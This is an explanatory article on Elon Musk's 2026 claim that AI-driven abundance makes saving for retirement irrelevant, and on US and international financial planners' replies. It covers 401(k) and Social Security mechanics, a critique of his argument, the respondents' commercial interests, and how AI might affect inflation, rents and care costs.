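# Financial planners' responses to Elon Musk's advice to stop saving for retirement

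## What Musk said about retirement saving

Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX and is the richest person in the world. In an interview published on 6 January 2026 by the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, he told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement, because savings would soon stop mattering. He expects artificial intelligence and robots to produce so much that people can have nearly any good or service they want, which he calls abundance. Financial advisers and personal-finance writers in the United States responded that ordinary people should keep saving.

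Most Americans rely on a compulsory public pension in old age and top it up with voluntary saving. A listener who followed Musk's advice would stop the voluntary saving and have only the pension to rely on.

### How Americans pay for retirement

Workers pay 6.2 per cent of their wages, up to a yearly ceiling, into Social Security, the public pension, and their employers pay the same amount. Workers later draw a monthly pension for life, which rises with prices. The government bases the amount on a worker's 35 best-paid years, using a formula that replaces a larger share of wages for low earners than for high earners. For someone on average pay, the pension replaces roughly 40 per cent of earnings. Workers can claim a reduced pension from the age of 62, and those born in 1960 or later get the full amount at 67. This year's payroll taxes go to current pensioners rather than into individual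 accounts, and a trust fund built from past surpluses covers the shortfall.

Few people want to live on 40 per cent of their old salary, and Congress gives tax breaks to those who save for retirement in special accounts. The main kind is the 401(k), which an employer runs. The worker picks a percentage of pay, the employer sends it directly to the account, and the worker chooses from a menu of investment funds. An individual retirement account, or IRA, works similarly but without an employer. Anyone with earnings can open one at a bank or broker, though the yearly contribution limit is far lower, at $7,500 in 2026 for people under 50, compared with $24,500 for a 401(k). With a traditional account of either kind, savers pay no income tax on what they put in but pay it on what they take out in old age. With a "Roth" account, they pay income tax on what they put in but not on what they take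 out in old age. Taking money out before the age of 59½ usually costs a 10 per cent penalty on top of any tax due.

Many employers also add money in proportion to what the worker contributes, which is called the employer match. A common formula is 50 cents for each dollar the worker contributes, up to 6 per cent of pay. On a salary of $60,000, a worker who contributes the full 6 per cent saves $3,600 a year and receives another $1,800. A worker who contributes nothing gets no match. The money then compounds for decades, as each year's return earns returns in later years. At a real return (the return after inflation) of 5 per cent a year, one dollar becomes about $4.30 after 30 years.

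Musk's advice can affect only voluntary retirement saving. A worker who follows it still pays payroll tax and earns a Social Security pension, but gives up the 401(k) or IRA and usually the employer match as well. Musk mentioned neither 401(k)s nor Social Security in the exchange and spoke only of "retirement", though both programmes appear in the headline of the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security*.

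### The exchange on *Moonshots*

The host, Peter Diamandis, is an entrepreneur and the executive chairman of the XPrize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology. He and his co-host, Dave Blundin, talked to Musk for nearly three hours at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. Two transcripts are available, one under the episode's title, *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy* (2026), from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, and one from The Singju Post (2026), a transcript website. They agree almost word for word on the passage about saving.

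Just over an hour into the conversation, Diamandis asked how universal high income would work. This is Musk's term for everyone enjoying a high standard of living without needing to work. Musk assumed a future with more digital intelligence than human intelligence, more humanoid robots than people, and "a benign scenario", by which he meant *Star Trek* and not *The Terminator*. He said everyone could then have whatever they wanted. When Diamandis pressed him on the mechanism, Musk called it a good question that still needed figuring out. Diamandis said he worried about the next three to seven years. Musk agreed that the transition, the years in which AI displaces jobs but abundance has not yet reached everyone, "will be bumpy", and predicted social unrest and immense prosperity at the same time.

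Diamandis then suggested that none of this was about taxation and redistribution. Musk agreed and said he was open to ideas. He admitted that "it's not like I got this all figured out", referring to universal high income, six minutes before his remark on saving. He guessed that prices would fall, but said again that he did not know the answers. He said he had decided to look on the bright side because, for quality of life, it is "better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right".

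Diamandis said that if labour and intelligence cost nothing, company profits will soar, but even with falling prices, somebody will still need money to buy what the companies make. He asked whether the government would tax those profits and pay them out as income, and called this an important question to think through. Musk replied that he had "one side recommendation", which was to not worry about "squirreling money away for retirement". Diamandis began, "Either we're not going to be here", and Musk finished the sentence by saying that otherwise you won't need to save. "If any of the things that we've said are true," Musk said, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant." Diamandis added that people would have the home, the health care and the entertainment, and that services would be there to support them.

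Diamandis had asked who would have money. In his recommendation, Musk assumed that everybody would, or that nobody would need any. Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement* treated the reply as a dodge by a man who seemed unwilling to grant the government any role. It was a dodge, but Musk did grant the government a role later in the conversation. About ten minutes after that reply, Diamandis urged him to put more thought into universal high income, and Musk said that the one thing government could do was "just issue people money".

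The sentence that Diamandis began and Musk finished covers only two futures, one in which humanity is gone and one in which it has abundance, and a retirement account is indeed useless in both. It leaves out all the futures in between, such as those where AI speeds up economic growth but rent and nursing care stay expensive, where abundance reaches only some people, or where it doesn't arrive until 2065. In those futures, retired people live off savings. Seconds later Blundin said that the way things unfold is "fundamentally impossible to predict", and Musk agreed, saying "it's called singularity for a reason". (The singularity is the supposed point past which AI improves itself too fast for anyone to see what comes next.) It is hard to hold that view and also be sure enough about 2046 to tell people how to prepare for it.

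### Two readings of "10 or 20 years"

Press reports and transcripts punctuate Musk's famous sentence differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, put the full stop after "retirement in 10 or 20 years", followed by Musk's remark that it won't matter. Gizmodo did the same, as did Fortune (2026) in an article on four of his predictions. Both transcripts put the full stop after "retirement" and begin the next sentence "In 10 or 20 years it won't matter." Musk was speaking, so the punctuation was added in transcription. The transcript under the episode's title also garbles Blundin's name, which suggests that software produced it, so there is no special reason to trust its punctuation.

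With the late full stop, Musk is advising people who will retire between about 2036 and 2046. If they stop work at 67, they are now between 47 and 57. This group doesn't strictly include 30-year-olds, though Musk would presumably give them the same advice with more confidence. With the early full stop, he is predicting that savings will stop mattering for people of all ages at some point between 2036 and 2046.

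The choice of reading matters little for a 30-year-old but a good deal for a 57-year-old. If she retires in 2036 and abundance arrives in 2046, the far end of Musk's range, she will need money for the ten years in between. On the first reading, Musk has told her not to bother saving for those years. On the second, he has only told her that savings will be irrelevant by the time she is 77, so she still has to fund those years even if she believes the forecast.

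The second reading is more likely, because Musk usually uses this span of years to predict when abundance will arrive, not when anyone will retire. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, quotes him as saying that AI and robotics will make work optional "in less than 20 years", and perhaps in as few as 10 or 15. His follow-up on the podcast, that "you won't need to save for retirement", also doesn't mention an age group.

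### The same claim before and after January

Musk had made a similar claim before the podcast. On 17 December 2025 he replied on X, his social network, to the investor Ray Dalio. Dalio had just announced that he would follow the computer magnate Michael Dell and his wife Susan in giving money to "Trump accounts", the savings and investment accounts that Congress created in 2025 for newborns and other young Americans. According to Fortune (2025), Dalio thought that such accounts, with their compound growth, would teach young people about money and set them on a path to financial independence. Musk called the Dells' donation "a nice gesture", but wrote that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money". Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* gives the same wording. Musk's claim here is broader than the one he made on *Moonshots*, since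 it covers all saving and has no date.

Musk probably made the two statements only days apart. On the podcast, Diamandis cited a survey from mid-December and Musk referred to 2026 as "next year", so the recording dates from the second half of December 2025. Shortly before that, Musk had said on another podcast, *People by WTF*, that money "disappears as a concept" once AI and robots can satisfy all human needs. He said the best picture of this future was in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines provide for everyone.

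Another of Musk's remarks made news in June 2026 but dated from March. On 11 June, the day before SpaceX's stock-market debut made Musk a trillionaire, Diamandis posted a clip in which Musk said that money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future", a much vaguer timeframe than 10 or 20 years. The words come from a second podcast episode, *Elon Musk* (2026), which Moonshots with Peter Diamandis released on 17 March, though Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status*, described the conversation as recent. Diamandis had interviewed Musk by video link before an audience at his Abundance Summit, on 11 March according to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026).

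*Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Musk told *The Economist* in a July interview that AI and robotics would make money irrelevant by 2036. He argued that people want money for goods and services, and that machines will produce more of both than anyone can consume. Of the dates in this series of statements, 2036 is the firmest, and it is at the early end of the range from January.

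On Thursday 29 October 2026, Musk replied to an X user who had joked about justifying "questionable financial decisions" by the coming abundance but advised others not to be "totally reckless". Musk wrote that saving "for the distant future is pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance". Dellinger (2026), in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*, quotes both posts, and Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars*, places the reply in the early morning. "Pointless" is blunter than "don't worry", and Musk dropped the "if" he had used in January. But "the distant future" is narrower than his reply to Dalio, because it doesn't cover the money a household keeps for a broken boiler or a lost job.

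### The argument in steps

Musk has never set his reasoning out in order. Assembled from the January conversation and the statements around it, it comes to this:

1. AI and robots will make what people need nearly free.
2. Everyone will get access to it.
3. This will happen within 10 to 20 years.
4. Savings will then make no difference to a retired person's life.

Therefore there is no need to save now.

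The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If the first is true and the second false, goods are cheap, but a retired person with no wages or savings may still be unable to pay for them. If the first two are true and the third false, abundance comes too late for someone who retires in 2040. The fourth claim does not follow from the others. Royle asks who would get the larger home in the better location once money has disappeared. If it goes to whoever can pay, then money has not disappeared and savings still matter.

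Musk's own condition was much weaker. He said that saving would be irrelevant if *any* of the things they had discussed were true, which cannot be right if taken literally. In the previous 15 minutes, he had also said that AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs and that social unrest was coming. If only those two predictions came true, a 50-year-old accountant would have no salary, no universal high income and a good deal of turmoil, and would need savings more than before. Perhaps Musk only meant "if we are even roughly right", but he would still have to be roughly right about all four premises together.

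Musk's advice is sound only for someone who is nearly certain that all four premises are true, because a person who stops saving at 40 and discovers at 60 that Musk was wrong cannot get those twenty years of saving back. A saver who thinks each premise is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at about 66 per cent (0.9⁴), which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance of needing the money. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole argument, the saver has to be almost 99 per cent sure of each premise. Musk did not draw the milder conclusion that people might save somewhat less than they used to, which would require less certainty.

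Musk himself does not claim such certainty. At the March summit he warned against complacency, said that the possible outcomes are "not all great", and put the chance of a great future at about 80 per cent, maybe more. He set no deadline, so a great future that begins in 2070 would count, and his odds on abundance by 2046 ought to be lower. Even if those odds were 80 per cent, all savers would share the remaining risk, unlike the risk of a house fire or an early illness, which affects only some of them. If abundance does not arrive in time, everyone who took the advice will reach retirement short of money.

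## Who answered him and what they advised

Advisers, economists and money writers began to answer Musk within ten days of the podcast, and nearly all told people to keep saving. In January Business Insider asked seven "personal finance and AI gurus" about his remark, and all said workers should not stop the automatic payments into their 401(k)s. Their answers were probably out by 16 January. That day the Thai news site Thairath Online published *No Need to Save for Retirement Anymore?* (2026), which drew on Business Insider's coverage, including a warning that people who stopped saving could run short if the world didn't change as Musk expects.

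### From January to May

Four New Zealanders had replied a day earlier in RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026). Dean Anderson, founder of the fund manager Kernel Wealth, said that hoping for governments or trillionaires to redesign the economy "is not a plan". Rupert Carlyon, founder of the savings provider Koura, called the advice "very rich" from a man with $720 billion put away. Shamubeel Eaqub, chief economist at the fund manager Simplicity, asked why anyone would not prepare, since a saver is fine whether the future goes well or badly. Christopher Walsh of the consumer site MoneyHub said that nobody will provide for your retirement except you, though New Zealand pays a state pension to nearly everyone over 65.

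On 27 January, Bloomberg published the most careful reply of the first month, *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement* (Schrager, 2026). Schrager is an economist and a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. She called herself an AI optimist with money in an index fund, which holds a slice of the whole stock market. She considered several possible futures and concluded that people would need savings even in the best of them, partly because they would live longer.

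Ted Jenkin, who has given financial advice for almost 35 years, called Musk's remark "reckless advice" in an opinion piece for Fox News. He probably wrote it in January too, because he put Musk's fortune at $600 billion to $750 billion, less than the nearly $800 billion another respondent cited by mid-February. He gave the fullest list of things to do instead.

Nash Riggins, a finance writer, responded to Musk in two January articles for the market-data site Barchart. In one, he called Musk's idea "a reckless dream to be broadcasting" and wrote that abundance "is not and never will be equitable". He was much milder in the other, which Yahoo Finance also ran on 30 January as *Elon Musk Says Retirement Savings Will Be ‘Irrelevant’* (2026). He granted that Musk's claims are "grounded in some practical theory" and thought that governments could one day pay everyone a share of what AI produces,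 given the political will, citing Alaska's yearly dividend to residents and Iran's cash transfers as precedents.

Riggins contradicts himself across the two articles. In one he says abundance will never be equitable, but in the milder one he says political will could turn it into a dividend for everyone. In the milder article he also understates Musk's position, writing that Musk expects only that the basics will become very cheap and is "not advising you to stop paying into your IRA". Musk went further on both points. Riggins advises keeping the 401(k) in both articles.

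Four more people replied in GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement*. The article appeared no later than 11 February 2026, when Greenleaf Trust published a notice under the same title about the comments of its chief investment officer, Nicholas Juhle. Juhle called Musk's statement irresponsible and said that anyone who bets their financial security on it "had better be right". Eric Mangold, founder of Argosy Wealth Management, said you don't want to reach retirement with nothing because of something someone said years before. Danny Ray, founder of the life-insurance firm PinnacleQuote, described saving as a buffer in case the future turns out "slower or messier than expected". Kaveh Vahdat, who runs the generative AI company RiseAngle, agreed that AI could surpass the intelligence of all humans together by 2030, but saw nobody building the systems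 that would share out the proceeds.

GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Claims AI Will End Retirement Saving* covered only the response of Adam Bergman, the founder of IRA Financial. He told Americans to keep paying into 401(k)s and Roth IRAs and to look for other ways to save. Emma Caplan-Fisher gave Americans similar advice in Moneywise's *Musk says saving for retirement ‘won’t matter’ in 10 or 20 years*, probably in mid-February. She adapted it for Canadians in Money.ca's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement ‘won’t matter’*, replacing the 401(k) with Canadian tax-favoured accounts. She named no adviser in either article, and in both she wrote that Musk was describing a theoretical economy and not giving financial advice, although he had introduced the remark as a "recommendation".

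Academics said less. The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026), posted on 10 February, reports that Olivia Mitchell, a Wharton professor who studies pensions, called the advice risky and potentially damaging. The same month, South Africa's Knysna-Plett Herald (2026) ran a reply that compared Musk's view to a speculative investment, which may pay off spectacularly or lose everything.

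Kerry Hannon, a columnist at Yahoo Finance, gathered three more opinions on 5 May, and Noude (2026) later retold them in French in *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*. Conor Kelly of Prime Capital Financial admires Musk but thought that planning for a world without money was a big gamble. He expected AI-driven abundance to make scarce assets such as property more valuable. Dan Galli, a planner in Massachusetts, recalled that the futuristic promises of his childhood had come only partly true in sixty years. Pam Krueger, who founded the adviser-referral service Wealthramp, asked why, if she believed Musk, she shouldn't empty her 401(k) and spend it all now. That would make sense if savings were soon to be worthless, but she answered that Musk's situation is not hers, or yours.

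Several websites ran the same few experts' replies, so a reader could easily overestimate how many experts had responded. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a trade site for advisers, carried Schrager's column on the day Bloomberg published it, and other sites followed. Greenleaf Trust told its clients that Juhle had spoken to Yahoo Finance, although his comments also appear under GOBankingRates' name.

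### After the October post

Musk's post of 29 October set off a second round of responses. Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*, replied the same day on the investing site 24/7 Wall St. She compared his forecast with the average Social Security pension for a retired worker, about $2,095 a month. Most people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pay a standard premium of $202.90, which leaves about $1,892 for rent, food and everything else. A 3.6 per cent increase in 2027 will add about $75 to the pension. Her figures show how little a person without savings has to live on today, but they have no bearing on Musk's prediction, which was about that person's bills in 2046.

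InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026) noted that Musk did not explain his position in any detail. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026) treated his claim as dependent on abundance arriving, a condition Musk had left out of the post.

Much of the expert opinion in this round was old. On 2 November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) reported that "seven financial and technology experts" disagreed with Musk. It was probably reusing quotations from Business Insider's January panel, which also had seven members from finance and AI and raised the same worries about unequal gains and the future of Social Security. Noude's article appeared on the same day and openly relied on Hannon's column from May. People who spoke in January or May could not have considered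 what AI systems did in the following months, so quoting them again in November does not show whether they had changed their minds.

The newest reply came on 29 November from Varghese, who edits the personal-finance pages of Gulf News in the United Arab Emirates. Many of his readers are foreigners who will retire elsewhere, and his article, *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, asked which country would pay them Musk's universal high income. Unlike the other respondents, he also said what would have to happen before saving less made sense.

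### Did anyone agree with Musk?

None of the named advisers or economists told people to stop saving or to save less for now. A column on the advisory firm Prime Financial's website says advisers "largely agree" in refusing to drop their retirement plans on Musk's word.

Several agreed with parts of his forecast. Vahdat accepted his date for superhuman AI, Krueger accepted that automation is already lowering some costs, and Schrager expects AI to make Americans richer. In the newsletter that summed up its panel, Business Insider wrote that "You can't completely discredit Musk's take", because technology can overturn conventional wisdom quickly. Its example was computer programming, which looked like a secure career five years earlier. That example is equally an argument against Musk's advice, since a programmer who loses a secure career will need savings.

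Musk finds more agreement among technology executives. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the bitcoin investor Michael Saylor also expects AI to bring abundance, though he disagrees with Musk about how far it will go. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has predicted "a new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. But rents could still be high in such an era, and neither forecast is advice about a 401(k).

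Financial advisers have no special knowledge of whether robots will make most goods nearly free by 2046, so their wide agreement is weak evidence on that question. It is better evidence about what savers should do while the answer is unknown, because advisers know about tax, markets and what retired people spend, and planning under uncertainty is a large part of their job.

### The steps they recommended

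Jenkin's list has six main steps: take the employer match, build an emergency reserve, pay down expensive debt, invest every month, diversify, and review the plan once a year. Caplan-Fisher recommends most of the same steps. Neither explains every step, but the reasons are standard.

The match comes first because it is an immediate gain. The worker in the earlier example gets $1,800 for her $3,600, a return of 50 per cent before the money has grown at all. It would pay her to take the match even if she believed Musk and meant to spend the money early. Suppose she pays income tax at 12 per cent. If she takes the $3,600 as wages, she keeps $3,168. If she puts it in a traditional 401(k), collects the match, and later withdraws the $5,400 with tax and the 10 per cent penalty, she keeps $4,212. (She would usually have to leave the employer before making the withdrawal, and some employers take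 back part of the match from people who leave within a few years.)

An emergency reserve lets people cover a sudden expense without taking on credit-card debt or withdrawing early from a retirement account. According to a Federal Reserve survey cited in the Miami Herald, only 55 per cent of American adults have enough saved to cover three months of expenses. Retirees need a reserve too. HousingWire, a trade publication for the mortgage industry, cites Boston College research in which 83 per cent of retirees faced unexpected costs, averaging about $6,000 a year. Musk's own forecast of a "bumpy" transition is another reason to keep a reserve, since people who lose their jobs during it will need money to live on.

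Paying off a credit card that charges 20 per cent interest saves 20 per cent a year for certain, and no safe investment pays as much. This step also depends least on anyone's view of AI, because the interest is due this year.

Jenkin recommends investing every month, and a 401(k) does this automatically on payday. The saver buys at high prices in some months and low prices in others, and never has to decide when to buy. Without such a routine, someone who has just heard that money will soon be irrelevant may find it easy to put off investing for another year.

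Diversifying means spreading money over many companies and kinds of asset, so that no single failure can ruin the saver. AI makes this more useful, because nobody knows which companies will gain from it. Varghese points out that people with a diversified fund may already own shares in businesses that use AI, and will benefit if those businesses keep the money it saves them as profit. These people are partly protected if the technology develops as Musk predicts but the gains go to shareholders rather than to everyone.

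The yearly review is meant to catch changes in a person's life, and Caplan-Fisher mentions income, debt, health and family. It is also the natural time to ask whether AI has changed what retirement will cost, but neither she nor Jenkin says what to look for.

### What the advice leaves out

Jenkin could have published the same six steps ten years ago. They are good general practice, but they don't address a reader's question about AI. The respondents rarely mention amounts. Caplan-Fisher cites a guideline from the fund manager Fidelity that Canadians will need about 70 per cent of their working income in retirement, but nobody asks whether AI should change a figure like that. Jenkin also doesn't say which steps a household should put first if it can't afford all of them.

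The planners also don't tailor their advice to age, which matters a great deal to anyone who takes Musk's dates seriously. A 30-year-old will retire long after 2046, while a 62-year-old may spend most of her retirement before then. Terzo comes closest to advice for a particular age. She argues that the age at which people claim Social Security matters more than any AI forecast, because waiting from 62 to 70 adds about $1,080 a month for life.

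But Musk's forecast bears directly on this decision. Under the standard rules for people born in 1960 or later, a gap of $1,080 a month corresponds to a monthly pension of about $1,400 at 62 or $2,480 at 70. A person who waits gives up roughly $134,000 over the eight years and needs a little over ten years of the larger pension to get it back. Someone who is 62 now would break even at about 80, in 2044. She would be better off claiming early if money stops mattering before then, but better off waiting if it doesn't and she lives to 90. Terzo doesn't consider this, although a client who had heard the podcast might ask an adviser about it.

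Only Varghese says what would justify saving less. Either the cost of housing or of the care a person expects to need would have to fall and stay down, or the person would need a dependable new source of income. He advises people to save whatever they can until they can put a figure on one of these changes. Households can use this test because it depends on bills and payments they can check, not on how impressive the latest AI model is. However, he sets no thresholds, such as how far rents would have to fall or for how long.

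### What the respondents sell

Many of the people who told the public to keep saving earn their living from savers.

| Respondent | Where and when (2026) | Work | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, Carlyon, Eaqub | RNZ, 15 January | Fund managers | More savings to manage |
| Schrager | Bloomberg, 27 January | Economist and columnist | Owns an index fund |
| Jenkin | Fox News, probably January | Financial adviser | Demand for advice |
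| Riggins | Barchart, January | Finance writer | None apparent |
| Mitchell | Pension Research Council, 10 February | Professor | None apparent |
| Juhle, Mangold | GOBankingRates, by 11 February | Wealth managers | More savings to manage |
| Ray | GOBankingRates, by 11 February | Life insurance | Sales of insurance |
| Vahdat | GOBankingRates, by 11 February | AI company founder | Gains from optimism about AI |
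| Bergman | GOBankingRates, probably early 2026 | Founder of IRA Financial | Provides retirement accounts |
| Caplan-Fisher | Moneywise, probably February | Writer | None apparent |
| Kelly, Galli | Yahoo Finance, 5 May | Advisers | Demand for advice |
| Krueger | Yahoo Finance, 5 May | Adviser referrals | Demand for advisers |
| Varghese | Gulf News, 29 November | Money editor | None apparent |

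The websites have commercial interests. Yahoo Finance's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Make Saving for Retirement Unnecessary* (2026), a Benzinga article, rebuts Musk and recommends an adviser-matching service that may pay the publishers a commission. Terzo's article carries a sponsor's promotion for a guide to retirement income. GOBankingRates will also publish either praise or criticism of Musk, depending on which makes a headline. Its *Elon Musk’s Top Tips That Will Save Retirees From Financial Disaster* presents him as "a source of financial wisdom".

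The planners' having something to sell doesn't refute their advice. It does make their word alone weak evidence, because people in that position may well say the same thing whether or not it is true. But anyone can check their arguments, including the calculation that favours the employer match.

Bergman's firm looks after more than $8 billion in retirement assets, mostly in accounts that let savers hold things like property and private companies. He told GOBankingRates that Social Security "can go bankrupt in the next five years". The Miami Herald reported a projection that the trust fund could run out as early as fiscal 2032, after which benefits would fall by 23 to 28 per cent unless Congress acted. That would be a serious cut, but pensioners would still receive about three-quarters of their money. "Bankrupt" wrongly suggests they would get nothing, which makes a private account look more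 necessary.

He also reaches the same advice from opposite assumptions. In the interview, he expected AI to change jobs more than eliminate them, and told people to save. In his IRA Financial article, *Why Elon Musk Is Wrong About Retirement*, he supposed that machines do most of the work, and concluded that saving becomes even more important because the machines' owners will collect the returns. Both arguments may be sound, since the second only considers what would follow if Musk were right about the technology. But he provides retirement accounts and advises saving in both cases, so it makes sense to test each argument separately.

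The same standard applies to Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots and are worth more if the public expects abundance from both. It also applies to his critics' favourite point, that saving is easy to dismiss when you have $700 billion. Musk's wealth doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it protects him if it is, while a listener who followed his advice could be left without enough money for a comfortable old age.

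The advisers' own interests probably don't explain their advice to keep saving, because Schrager and Mitchell, who have no accounts to sell, give the same advice. Those interests are more likely to have affected what the advisers left out, if they had any effect. None of the advisers asked whether clients could save 12 per cent of their pay instead of 15, and a wealth manager who charges a percentage of what clients hold has little reason to raise that question.

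## Whether AI will make a retiree's costs nearly free

Musk predicted on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast that "tens of billions of robots" would make anything or provide any service for "basically next to nothing", GOBankingRates reported. This prediction is the first premise of his case against saving. Diamandis said on *Moonshots* that once robots do the physical work and AI does the mental work, a product costs little more than its materials and electricity. He left out land, which retirees pay for through rent or property tax.

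### Money, output and prices

Musk's best guess was that abundance would reach people as falling prices. In The Singju Post's transcript, he defines prices as the ratio of output to the money supply, which is inverted. PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives* quotes him the same way, so he probably misspoke. In his July interview with *The Economist*, quoted by the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, he correctly said that inflation depends on the ratio of money to goods and services. Both times he plainly meant that prices fall if output grows faster than the money supply.

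Economists write this as the quantity equation, MV = PY. M is the stock of money, meaning cash and bank deposits. V is velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar buys something newly produced. P is the average price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services. Both sides equal a year's total spending, so the equation is true by definition. Solving for P gives P = MV/Y.

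Musk's example for *The Economist* was a 1,000 per cent rise in output (Y), which would make it eleven times as large. If the money supply (M) became five times as large over the same period and the velocity of money (V) didn't change, the price level (P) would fall to 5/11 of what it was. Goods that used to cost $100 would then cost about $45 on average.

The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticises Musk for reducing prices to a simple ratio. One weakness is that he ignores velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. People who expect prices to keep falling may put off spending, which lowers velocity and pushes prices down further. If they came to believe that money would soon be worthless, they would hurry to spend it, and prices would rise.

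Musk also assumes that nobody will be able to expand the money supply as fast as output, and Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 he predicted "significant deflation" for this reason. But a central bank creates money electronically and can create as much as it likes. The Federal Reserve aims for prices to rise by 2 per cent a year, and it would respond to a general fall by adding money. Musk told Diamandis that governments would try to do this. If they succeeded, average prices would not fall, and people would get their share of abundance through higher incomes, which would be little help to a retired person living on a fixed number of dollars.

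### Would universal payments cause inflation?

In April 2026 Musk posted on X that federal cheques were the best answer to unemployment caused by AI, and that they would not cause inflation because output would grow much faster than the money supply. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts that AI will push prices down, as any technology that raises productivity should. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long argued for a basic income, called Musk's forecast about inflation possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

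Bergman had already taken the opposite view. "If you give everyone $50,000, you're just going to create more inflation," he told GOBankingRates, and he blamed the pandemic stimulus cheques for inflation that Americans still faced. On *Moonshots*, Musk had cited the same cheques as proof that the government can simply send people money.

The equation shows the conditions under which each man is right. Suppose the government pays everyone with newly created money and velocity stays constant. Average prices then hold steady only if output grows as fast as the money stock, which was about $22 trillion at the end of 2025. The table shows how much new money different growth rates would allow, shared among 340 million Americans.

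| Growth in output in one year | New money that leaves average prices unchanged | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (an ordinary good year) | $0.55 trillion | $1,600 |
| 26% (tenfold growth in ten years) | $5.7 trillion | $17,000 |
| 77% | $17 trillion | $50,000 |

Bergman is right by a wide margin in an economy like today's. Musk would be right if output grew at the "high double digit" rates he mentioned on the podcast, though even 26 per cent growth would cover only a third of Bergman's $50,000 in the first year. The cheques would be inflationary now by Musk's own test, which is whether output grows faster than the money supply. In a transcript published by PolitiQuote, he concedes that AI has not yet made that happen.

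The pandemic partly supports Bergman. The money stock grew by about 40 per cent between early 2020 and the end of 2024, while real output grew by about 12 per cent. With constant velocity, prices should have risen by 25 per cent, and they rose by about 22 per cent. But the stimulus cheques came to a little over $800 billion, while the money stock grew by some $6 trillion, so the cheques can't have caused most of the inflation.

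Bergman's argument is much weaker if taxes pay for the cheques, because the government is then moving existing money rather than creating more. Prices might still rise a little if the people who receive the money spend it faster than the taxpayers would have. Some prices could rise a lot even if the average stayed the same, because sending everyone a cheque doesn't create more homes in places where people want to live.

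### Cheap goods and expensive homes

The price level is an average, so it can fall without each person's costs falling as much. Ray objected to Musk on this basis, telling GOBankingRates that automation might make gadgets and clothes cheaper, but that housing, healthcare and taxes determine whether a retirement is secure or stressful. Riggins took Musk to be promising only that the basics would become very cheap, but an older person's basics are largely housing and care.

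A very small economy shows how both men could be right. People spend $100 a year, half of it on 50 baskets of goods at $1 each and half on 50 rented rooms at $1 each. Robots then cut the price of a basket to 10 cents, and people buy twice as many, which costs them $10. The money supply (M) and the rate at which it is spent (V) haven't changed, so total spending is still $100. If nobody builds more rooms and people spend the other $90 on rent, each room costs $1.80.

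Measured at the old prices, this economy's output of goods and housing has risen from $100 to $150. P has therefore fallen by a third, as Musk predicts, but rents have risen by 80 per cent. A tenant who lives on one basket and one room used to pay $2 and now pays $1.90, so her costs have fallen by 5 per cent, while those of her neighbour, who owns his room, have fallen by 90 per cent.

Real rents would probably rise by less, because people would spend some of the freed money on travel or meals out and robots would put up more buildings. Varghese grants that robots may make an apartment block cheaper to build, but says rent still depends on how many homes a place has and how many people want to live there. Even if construction became nearly free, a flat near one's grandchildren might not, because the land under it is scarce and local rules often limit building. About four in five American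 households headed by someone over 65 own their home, so rising rents threaten a large minority. Owners still pay property tax, which tends to follow land values and local wages.

### Why hands-on work gets dearer

Some services are hard to automate because the labour is the product. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described the problem in the 1960s, using musicians as their example. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players the same half-hour as it did in 1826, but the players earn far more now because otherwise they would take other jobs. This effect is known as Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in some industries, wages rise across the economy, and prices rise in industries where productivity has not.

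Suppose a factory worker and a carer both earn $20 an hour, and new machines double what the factory worker produces in an hour. Her employer can pay her $40 without raising prices. The care agency now has to offer close to $40 or lose its staff, but a carer still looks after one person at a time, so an hour of care costs about twice as much.

People with jobs can usually afford the rising price of services such as home care because their wages have gone up too. Retired people have no wages and often rely on Social Security, which takes account of average pay up to the year a worker turns 60 but rises only with consumer prices once she has claimed it. An 85-year-old who pays for help at home can therefore fall further behind every year, even as the economy gets richer.

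In the column that Advisor Perspectives carried, Schrager argues that if AI turns out like railways or electricity, people will still have to pay for home care that involves human labour. If AI is far more powerful, she argues, wages will probably rise for people who do what it can't, including carers.

Her second prediction is less certain than the first. Baumol's mechanism raises carers' wages because carers could leave for better-paid jobs. If AI replaces accountants and programmers instead of making them more productive, many of them may look for hands-on work, and the competition could hold carers' wages down. Musk expects white-collar jobs to go first, so on his forecast carers could be plentiful and retirees able to afford them for years before there is a capable robot nurse.

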